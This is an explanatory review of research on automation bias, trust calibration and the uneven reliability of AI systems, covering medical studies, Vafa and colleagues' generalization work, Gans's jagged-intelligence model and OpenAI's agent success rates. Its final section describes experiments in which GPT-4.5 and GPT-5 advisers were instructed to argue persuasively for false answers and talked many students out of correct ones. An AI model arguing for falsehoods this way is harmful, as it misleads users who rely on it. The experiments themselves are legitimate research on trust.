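In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, which was to type in their top three diagnoses for each case. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and they found that medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

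The physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before giving their own. With written explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Yet the order did not affect final accuracy for physicians or the public.

Experience protected radiologists less in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after being given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

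An unbroken run of correct suggestions, like the ten here, should reduce monitoring, but every radiologist saw them, so we can't tell how much they contributed. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so we can't infer much about ordinary practice from the size of the drop.

Time pressure can increase people's reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, professionals shifted their judgments towards an AI's predictions, and did so more under time pressure. Those with more experience relied on the AI less, although this may also have led them to underuse accurate advice.

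*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more reassuring result from a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The trial found that they caught most hallucinations and that there were fewer errors overall with their oversight. These errors arose naturally, and the cardiologists often described them as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations they noticed.

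*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found overreliance or related biases in ten of them. In other studies, clinicians relied too little on the system, dismissing its alerts or losing trust in it after errors that were within its expected performance.

### Why fluent text hides errors

People usually judge a writer's knowledge partly by the writing. Clumsy grammar, vague wording and missing details are useful warning signs in human writing, because someone who doesn't understand a lease will struggle to summarise it clearly. Language models weaken this connection. They produce false sentences in the same way as true ones, so both can have the same grammar, tone and level of detail. Many people in Ryser and colleagues' survey relied on poor quality as a clue, but this clue becomes less useful as models write better.

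Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked people to evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also tended to confuse correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency. They had been asked to judge the answers, so someone who just wants to finish an email would probably notice fewer errors.

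It is harder to show that fluency itself increases automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. Xu and colleagues' public experiment comes close to a test, since wrong predictions did more harm when they came with a written explanation than with a confidence figure. But the explanations added reasons as well as fluent wording. One said that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. The explanations rarely invented such features, but they often relied on ones that were unclear or only partly present. A cleaner test would keep the claims the same and vary only how fluently they were written.

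Doctors can compare such an explanation with what they already know. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that people with less experience may count the explanation as further evidence that the answer is right.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can still reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. If a lease summary quotes the notice clause and gives its page number, the tenant can check it in seconds. But a paragraph about why a mole looks asymmetrical doesn't give a lay reader a quick way to check the answer.

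### When not checking makes sense

One objection to this view is that people who don't check may be behaving sensibly, because preventing rare errors may not be worth the effort of checking. Anyone who follows a system that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and an experimenter who looks only at those cases will see bias.

In the skin experiment, lay people identified 69.7% of the images correctly without AI and 75.8% with it, but the AI alone was right on 83.3%. They would have done better by copying it every time. Wrong predictions clearly misled them, but overall they deferred too little. Written explanations made them defer more, which is why this group gained the most. Assuming the gains and losses in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, a written explanation would be worse than a bare confidence figure only if the AI were right less than about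 58% of the time.

These figures count a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though patients would consider a missed melanoma worse. Someone who is more worried about missing a cancer should be quicker to question a prediction that a mole is harmless than a prediction that it is dangerous.

The radiologists' mistakes were also partly excusable. Suppose a radiologist starts by considering every level of accuracy equally likely for the system. After ten correct suggestions in a row, they should put the chance that the next one is right at 11 in 12, or 92%. It was reasonable to rely on the system at that point, and the experimenters then made it much less accurate. This excuses the first few mistakes better than the later ones, since experienced radiologists should have begun to notice that some suggestions did not fit the images.

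Participants' incentives also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Online workers who want to finish as many jobs as possible have a good reason not to check the machine's answers, which can look like misplaced trust.

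The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Some may have seen the errors and decided they weren't worth fixing. But people with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer errors, which is harder to explain by effort alone.

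An experiment can distinguish bias from sensible reliance only if it includes correct advice as well as wrong advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of AI use must measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would get top marks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, members of the public followed incorrect advice in only 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. Making these people more suspicious of AI could easily have made their decisions worse. However, the study did not measure errors of omission, so it may understate the harm of trusting the system.

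The experiment also needs to measure people's accuracy on the same cases without help. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with AI support were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. A gap like this could arise simply because the cases that mislead an AI are also hard for people.

A comparison with human advice is also needed, because people may follow bad advice from anyone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

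Finally, the experimenter has to record whether people checked, since an answer accepted after a check looks the same as one accepted blindly. The experimenter can then vary how much effort a check takes, how serious an error is and how likely errors are. Sensible users should check more when checking takes less effort or errors are more serious. They should also check more when errors become more common, but only if they can tell that this has happened, and users who see few of the errors may not be able to.

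## The view that AI errors fall where users do not expect them

According to a third view, users misjudge where AI systems will fail, because these systems often fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones that people find hard. Users who see only a few of a system's errors have to guess where the rest are. With people, we usually guess by difficulty. If an accountant can value a company, we assume the accountant can also add up a column of figures. Older tools require even less guesswork, since a spreadsheet that adds up one column correctly will do the same for the next. On this view, neither habit works for AI systems, and the main problem is that users trust them on the wrong tasks, rather than too much or too little.

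Suppose the tenant tests the assistant on a dense clause about structural repairs and gets a perfect explanation. The tenant then lets it work out the last day for giving notice, which looks easy, and it miscounts the days. The tenant never asks it to translate the lease for a flatmate, which it would do well, because translating a legal document seems too hard. A general warning about AI would make the tenant more careful with the date but even less likely to ask for the translation.

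Some evidence suggests that people use themselves as a guide to what an AI system will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with money at stake. People made economic choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and predicted what a generative AI system would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose, and individuals tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. The experiment was about preferences, so it only suggests that people would make the same mistake about skills.

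### From one answer to the next question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) express this view mathematically and test it. They start from what they call the human generalization function, which describes how people use the answers they have seen to infer where else a system will succeed. For example, someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to handle elementary mathematics but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

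A benchmark normally gives every model the same questions. If p(x) is the share of the test devoted to question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, the model's score is the sum of p(x)t(x) over all the questions. Outside a test, people choose which questions to give a model based on what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions people choose to give model f. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, which raises this score, but people may also start giving it questions it can't answer, which lowers the score.

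In their example, one model can only do arithmetic. A broader model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user correctly recognizes the arithmetic model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the broader model handle multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy in use is 67%, against 100% for the arithmetic model, although it can answer everything the arithmetic model can.

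The broader model produced 100 extra right answers along with the 100 wrong ones, so this user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond calculus. If two models are each sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and one can answer everything the other can, some pattern of human choices will still make the weaker model more accurate in use. The proof shows only that such a pattern is possible, and people might never choose that way in practice.

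To find out how people do choose, the researchers surveyed participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU covers factual knowledge in subjects from mathematics to law, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks that its makers chose because language models struggled with them. The survey collected 18,972 judgments.

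In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change people's beliefs about the other question. The researchers call this sparse updating. It is mostly sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But a user could therefore see many answers and still have no idea how the system will do on most other tasks.

The researchers then used BERT, a small and fairly old language model that they trained on the earlier responses, to favour pairs of questions that were likely to change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. So people generalise in a consistent way, even if their conclusions are wrong.

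Wrong answers affected people's beliefs more than right ones. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also mattered. People were unlikely to change their minds about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after it correctly answered a basic question about colour, but were more likely to do so after it got the colour question wrong. Participants in the older target-detection experiments reasoned similarly when an aid missed easy targets. This reasoning works well for judging a chemistry student, but it assumes that anyone who can answer the harder question can also answer the easier one.

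The researchers found cases where such reasoning failed with Llama-2 70B, the largest version of a model that Meta released in 2023. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered a question about the positions of players in a soccer match, then failed on a second question with almost the same wording. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

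### Did larger models mislead people more?

The study's best-known result is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, then compared those beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They repeated the comparison for users with different standards for relying on a model. A user who needs to be 50% sure weighs right and wrong answers equally, while one who needs to be 99% sure gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one. The table shows the scores of four of the models. A higher score means people's beliefs fit the model's answers better.

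| How sure the user needs to be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% standard and worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which leads people to use them for too many tasks.

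In the 99% row, however, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score means that, on average, people gave its wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a difference this small could partly be due to chance.

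The score also doesn't reflect how many answers were wrong. Suppose a large model gets 20% of questions wrong and a small one gets 60% wrong, and that people accept wrong answers in proportion to how much they believe them. In 1,000 questions, they would accept about 124 wrong answers from the large model and 365 from the small one. A better reading of the finding is that people were no better at recognising where GPT-4 would fail, even though it failed less often. That still supports the view that people trust AI on the wrong tasks, but it doesn't show that careful users would have been safer with Alpaca.

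Vafa and colleagues mention other limits. Their respondents saw only one answer before judging the next question, while a regular user sees hundreds. They also modelled how people generalise about language models on average, and expected this to change as people became more familiar with them. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

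### Are easy questions easy for AI?

In 2024, users could only partly predict a language model's errors from how hard a question was for people. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a study in *Nature*, compared several families of models and found that they tended to do better on questions that were easy for people. But larger models with more training to follow instructions still had no range of easy questions on which users could count on them, so users still had to check the answers to easy questions.

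Tests of newer models have mostly found a similar partial match between what people find hard and what models get wrong, though models fail at some tasks people find easy and now also succeed at some they find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and language models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed, and the researchers found no single reason for its success. Someone who used this model only for puzzles that people can solve would miss much of what it can do.

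Other word puzzles have produced the opposite surprise. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. These common words were clearly in the models' training data, so a lack of vocabulary did not cause the misses. Which puzzles were hard also seemed to be more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two somewhat differently. If so, asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a person.

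Sometimes a model's errors depend more on the subject than on the difficulty of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave five French speakers questions on the six topics where models had done best and the six where they had done worst. On the models' worst topics, the people outscored the models. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed close to random guessing even on beginner questions. A user could therefore test a chatbot with a few beginner questions on a topic. Failing them would be a strong warning about the whole topic, though passing them would be weaker evidence that the chatbot could answer expert questions.

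Making a question easier can make a model do worse. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind changed well-known mathematics and logic puzzles so that the answers became trivial. The models were excellent at the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. A person who knows the hard version of a puzzle can make the same mistake, but usually notices it on rereading the question.

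The largest gap appeared in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models at their highest effort settings on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in an image. Three people got 96.1% right on average. GPT-5.5, the best model, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, although it is strong at reasoning and coding. The companies have since released newer models, so these scores may be out of date, but in July 2026 it was a serious mistake to assume that a model that could write complex software could also count shapes.

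Researchers designed several of these tests to be easy for people and hard for models. The results are therefore good evidence that such failures exist, but not of how often people encounter them at work, since most office tasks do not involve counting shapes.

A model can also be inconsistent on a task it is able to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests leading models on elementary tasks, including naming colours, and measures both whether a model succeeds at least once in four attempts and whether it succeeds all four times. Models from different companies failed tasks that are easy for people. If a model fails a task only some of the time, users cannot solve the problem by learning which tasks to avoid.

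Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this unevenness comes from the training data. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, which contains little about how people monitor their own thinking or change their approach when stuck. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to build an app for practising chess endgames in which one move wins. The models could write the hundreds of lines of code for a board with movable pieces, but their most common failure was including invalid positions. Mineault and colleagues note that a novice programmer might struggle with the movable pieces but would at least check that the app did its job. We would normally take a polished board as a sign that someone had checked the positions too. They expect newer models to fix this fault, but think that others will remain hard to predict.

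### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, works out how much uneven reliability harms a user who cannot see it. "Jagged" is the usual word for a system that is highly accurate on some tasks and poor at others that look similar. Gans begins by comparing such a system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the system can do correctly, and the spans between them are tasks where it has to guess from nearby ones. Longer spans sag more, just as the system's guesses are less accurate when the tasks it can do correctly are further apart.

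Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres would be wrong to trust the engineer's figure of 5.

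The full model replaces the bridge with a line of tasks, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. The system has the right answers at scattered "knowledge points" and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. Between two points, the true answer wanders randomly, so the system's guess is less certain the further a task is from the nearest knowledge point.

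For a task at distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error, or error variance, is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at either end and reaches X/4 in the middle. Over the gap, d averages X/2 and d² averages X²/3, so the average error variance is (X × X/2 − X²/3)/X = X/6. A gap that is twice as long therefore has twice the average error variance.

Gans assumes that the knowledge points lie at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length, so the average gap is 1/λ. As on the bridge, though, a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap. The average gap around a task is therefore the average of X² divided by the average of X, where X is the length of a gap. For points placed at random, this is (2/λ²)/(1/λ) = 2/λ, twice the plain average. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ).

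The user gains 1 − error/q from relying on an answer and nothing from doing without the system. Here, q is the error at which an answer is no longer worth having, and it is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who cannot see the gaps has to accept the average error, 1/(3λ), and gains 1 − 1/(3λq) per task. Such a user should adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Someone who worked from the average gap would set the threshold at 1/(6λ), half the correct value, and might adopt a system that leaves them worse off.

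### What it is worth to see the gaps

The bridge also illustrates how much a user gains from knowing where a system is reliable. Suppose a user has a tolerance of 1, which corresponds to an average span of 6 metres. Errors average 2/6 on the short spans and 8/6 on the long ones. For these spans, Gans's formulas give the following results.

| What the user knows and does | Share of tasks given to the system | Average gain per task |
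|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the gaps, always uses it | 100% | −0.13 |
| Cannot see the gaps, never uses it | 0% | 0 |
| Knows which span a task is in | 20% | 0.13 |
| Knows the expected error on each task | 43% | 0.24 |

The system is the same in every row, but it leaves someone who relies on it blindly worse off than having no system, while it helps someone who can see where it works. The user in the last row also uses it within about 1.2 metres of each end of the long spans, where a pylon is still close enough. In Lee and See's terms, this user has better resolution, because the user's trust responds to differences between tasks.

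Knowing the expected error on each task can bring a larger benefit when knowledge points are placed randomly. At the threshold where a user without this knowledge gains nothing, Gans's formula implies that a user who has it gains about 0.34 per task, about a third of the value of perfect answers to every task. Gans proves that this advantage shrinks as the system improves or the stakes fall, because there are then fewer tasks to avoid. Developers could supply some of this knowledge by accurately displaying how uncertain each answer is.

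### Why a better system stays uneven

In Gans's model, making a system larger or training it on more data adds knowledge points. Doubling the number of pylons could halve the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The average span then halves to 2.5 metres, and the walker's average halves to 3.4 metres. The walker's average is still 1.36 times the plain average, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. With randomly placed points, scaling also shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion on average, so errors get smaller but remain just as uneven relative to one another.

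On the denser bridge, the worst possible error is 4/4 = 1, which our user can just tolerate, so avoiding the long spans no longer helps. A user with a tolerance of 0.5 would still need to avoid them. Randomly placed points will always leave some unusually long gaps, but these become rarer. Constant relative unevenness can therefore explain why better systems still surprise people, without implying that the systems are as dangerous as before.

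Mineault and colleagues report a pattern in real models that resembles this. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a model completes half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, measured by how long the task would take a person. The length that models complete 80% of the time rose in proportion, remaining about a fifth of that figure. Success still falls off in the same way as tasks get longer, but at much greater lengths. This is only an analogy, because these figures compare long and short tasks, while Gans's model is about tasks that look alike.

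A developer can reduce unevenness by choosing where to add knowledge. A pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of a 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. Either way, the plain average falls from 5 metres to 3.3. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give both pylons the same score, although the first is far more useful to people on the bridge.

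### Why the map takes long to learn

Users could try to learn where a system is reliable by checking its answers. Gans models this as drawing a map, in which each check gives noisy information about one task and some information about similar ones. Even a user who always checks the task they are least sure about will need many checks if tasks can differ in many ways.

As a rough illustration, suppose that tasks differ in five respects, such as length, language and subject, and that each has four possible values, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 kinds of task. To tell whether the AI is 99% or 79% accurate on one kind, a user might check ten answers. All ten would be right 90% of the time if it is 99% accurate, and 9% of the time if it is 79% accurate. Doing this for every kind would take 10,240 checks. If only two of the five respects affect accuracy, and the user knows which, 160 checks would be enough.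 Someone who uses AI for one routine job can therefore learn its weak points fairly quickly, but someone who asks it about everything probably can't.

Gans's mathematical result is somewhat less pessimistic than its name, "a speed limit on mastery", because it guarantees a minimum speed at which a diligent user learns and does not rule out learning faster. After t checks, the largest uncertainty left on the map is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most information that t checks could provide about the whole map. For smooth maps, γ grows no faster than a power of log t, and the power rises with the number of ways in which tasks differ.

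The model is more convincing on what cautious users miss. People who avoid using the system for a kind of task won't notice if it improves there, because they see results only for the tasks they still give it. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Our tenant might have seen an early chatbot translate something terribly and never tried again. In the model, improvements on tasks far from any the user has tried are worth nothing to that user until they experiment.

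### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that matters most for ordinary users is that tasks are spread evenly along the line. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the average span they experienced would be 3.2 metres, well below the plain average. AI tasks could easily cluster on short spans too, since questions that many people ask are probably also common in the training data. The gaps would then most affect people with unusual tasks. Users may also deliberately steer towards or away from the gaps, and Vafa and colleagues found that users' guesses about where to go can be wrong.

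Gans's assumption that knowledge points are placed at random is also doubtful. More generally, the model's average error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. Random placement gives a CV of 1. Evenly spaced points would have a CV of 0 and half the error, while points clustered enough for a CV of 2 would have two and a half times the error. Training data probably is clustered, with far more about popular topics than obscure ones, but developers also look for known failures and train models to avoid them. The claim that unevenness survives scaling depends on the model's assumption that new knowledge arrives in the same pattern as the old, which could be false for a particular company.

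Gans relaxes this assumption later in the model by letting the system spend extra time reasoning about a task. Reasoning provides an additional, imperfect clue to the answer, which helps most where the error would have been largest. For example, a clue with an error of 0.5 reduces an error of 2 to 0.4 and an error of 0.1 to 0.08, so the larger error falls from 20 times the smaller one to about five times. This suggests that reasoning models should be less uneven than their predecessors. The visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* are a counterexample, since the models failed most of them even at their highest effort settings. Extra reasoning presumably does little to help a model that has misread the image.

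Real answers also behave differently from the model's wandering numbers. If a lease specifies three months' notice, an answer of two months is close but still wrong. Errors don't have to be random, either. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on an invented game in which every correct answer was known. Each board had a total that made it low (12 or less), high (24 or more) or neutral. The chances for the next board depended on whether the last non-neutral board had been low or high, and the network had to predict those chances. Its predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences they were about as far off as if it had confused low with high.

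Tsiokos tested every possible board and found that the networks' misreadings clustered on totals just above or below the cutoffs. Someone who knew the rules of the game could have predicted this and checked only those boards. Nobody has yet tested whether the errors of large systems also cluster near such boundaries. If they do, users who know their subject well could find the errors much faster than Gans's model implies.

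Gans assumes that a new version of a system is never worse at anything. This makes the abstention trap easier to study, because a user who sticks to familiar tasks is always safe. If an update could make some tasks worse, what a user had learned about where the system is reliable would go out of date, and caution after an update would make sense. Switching to another company's model is riskier still. In the visual test, none of the 85 problems was solved by all six models, and the sets of problems they solved overlapped only weakly.

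### Uneven success inside OpenAI

Even people who build AI systems use agents with very uneven success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much the company's coding agents were speeding up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

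An average of these figures would be a poor guide to how well the agents do either job. But the gap between them alone doesn't show that the agents failed where researchers expected them to succeed. Watching a training run and writing serving code are visibly different jobs, and an engineer might well have guessed which would go better. To test the view, OpenAI would have to ask researchers to predict the agents' success before each task and compare the predictions with the results.

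A low success rate can also be acceptable when failures are easy to spot. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of completing a coding task that would take a researcher three hours. On average, an attempt saves 45 minutes, so it is worthwhile if giving the instructions and checking the result take less time than that. This calculation no longer holds if the researcher mistakes faulty code for working code.

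The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, h(x|f) may have changed along with the model. If researchers had learned to choose more suitable tasks, the success rate would have risen even with no improvement in the agents, whereas if they had started handing over harder work, the figures would understate how much the agents improved.

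## Whether experience brings trust into line with accuracy

An assistant that is right 95% of the time has a 99.4% chance of giving a new user at least one wrong answer in the first hundred. The three views predict different attitudes to the hundredth answer. If people expect machines to be perfect, users who have noticed a mistake should trust the assistant less than its accuracy justifies, and many should have stopped using it. If people trust machines by default, they should check the hundredth answer less carefully than the first, unless something has drawn their attention to the errors. If people are mainly wrong about where AI fails, a hundred answers should help them judge the assistant on tasks they do often, but hardly at all on new ones.

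### How trust moves from trial to trial

Trust can recover after a machine fails. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. They could control its two pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic, and they rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked, fell sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40, and recovered after each fault. Lee and Moray modeled trust on each trial from the plant's output, any fault and trust on the previous trial. A fault therefore affected trust for several trials, but not permanently.

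In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, 75 people looked at 150 pictures and then tried to recognise them in 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw an algorithm's suggestion, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. Because each pair had only two pictures, this also told them whether the algorithm had been right. Its wrong suggestions changed their trust more than its right ones did. A wrong suggestion also reduced trust more when the person's final choice was wrong, and a right one raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong. People apparently judged the algorithm partly by their own results, although a wrong suggestion is equally strong evidence against an algorithm whether or not anyone follows it.

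If errors always count for more than successes, experience alone won't make trust accurate. Suppose a user keeps a tally of an assistant's right and wrong answers but counts each wrong one three times. If the assistant is right 270 times out of 300, the tally is 270 to 90, and the user thinks it is 75% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Another 300 answers with the same error rate would not change this estimate. If the user instead notices only ten of the 30 errors and counts the other 20 as right answers, the tally becomes 290 to 30, and the estimate rises to 91%. This is almost exactly right, but only because the missed errors offset the extra weight given to the noticed ones, and they would no longer do so on a task where errors were easier to see.

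Trust may also fail to recover when a machine improves. Dalhousie University describes an experiment in which people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right. Over 300 trials, the aid went from 50% reliable, no better than a coin toss, to 100%, but people's trust in it kept falling. In another group, whose aid started at 70%, trust did rise as the aid improved, so the very poor start seems to have caused the decline.

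People in the first group gave more accurate answers as the aid improved, which suggests they were following its advice even as they rated it less trustworthy. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested this by having 80 people answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Trust stayed flat whether the aid got better or worse. But when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between these two trends was clear, although neither trend was clear on its own.

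People could follow a better aid more often without trusting it more or learning the right answers, possibly because it tends to disagree with them when they are wrong. Suppose someone judges 70% of the pictures correctly. They would be right in 70% of their disagreements with a coin-toss aid, but in none of their disagreements with a perfect aid. People probably feel less sure of their answers when they are wrong, so they could switch more often when the perfect aid disagrees simply because of that doubt.

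In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) again tested 80 people, and told them the right answer after each of 300 trials. Trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one that performed at chance, even though by the end the first aid had fallen to chance and the second had become perfect. This was a small online experiment with a dull task, and some participants may have stopped paying attention to the ratings. Still, the result is evidence against the view that feedback is enough to correct trust.

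### Five conversations with an assistant

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, including whether the Earth is smoother, for its size, than a billiard ball. People in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

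Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. The students knew only that the adviser might be wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. After each conversation, students answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

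The second experiment left out this feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Its last conversation was about the correct answer each student had been most confident in, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. The participants in the fourth experiment were adults recruited online. Some of them played the adviser in place of the AI, which was now GPT-5. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

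| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right every time so far | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Answer the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Correct answer the student was sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Correct answer the student was sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. Confident answer, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
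| 4. Confident answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Students who got feedback responded strongly to the assistant's record. Without feedback, students found an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the assistant that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive, at 48% against 38%, though that difference could be due to chance.

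The 67% is a worse result for experience than it looks, because all of these students gave up a correct answer. Most of them were still being sensible. An assistant that has been right four times in a row has a 5 in 6 chance of being right again, by the same reasoning that excused the radiologists' first mistakes. The students' own confidence was much less reliable than they thought, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Together, these figures mean that a confident student who disagrees with the assistant has only about a 20% chance of being right. Feedback had taught the students how accurate the assistant was in general, but this couldn't protect them on the one question it got wrong. The view that people trust AI on the wrong tasks describes this problem.

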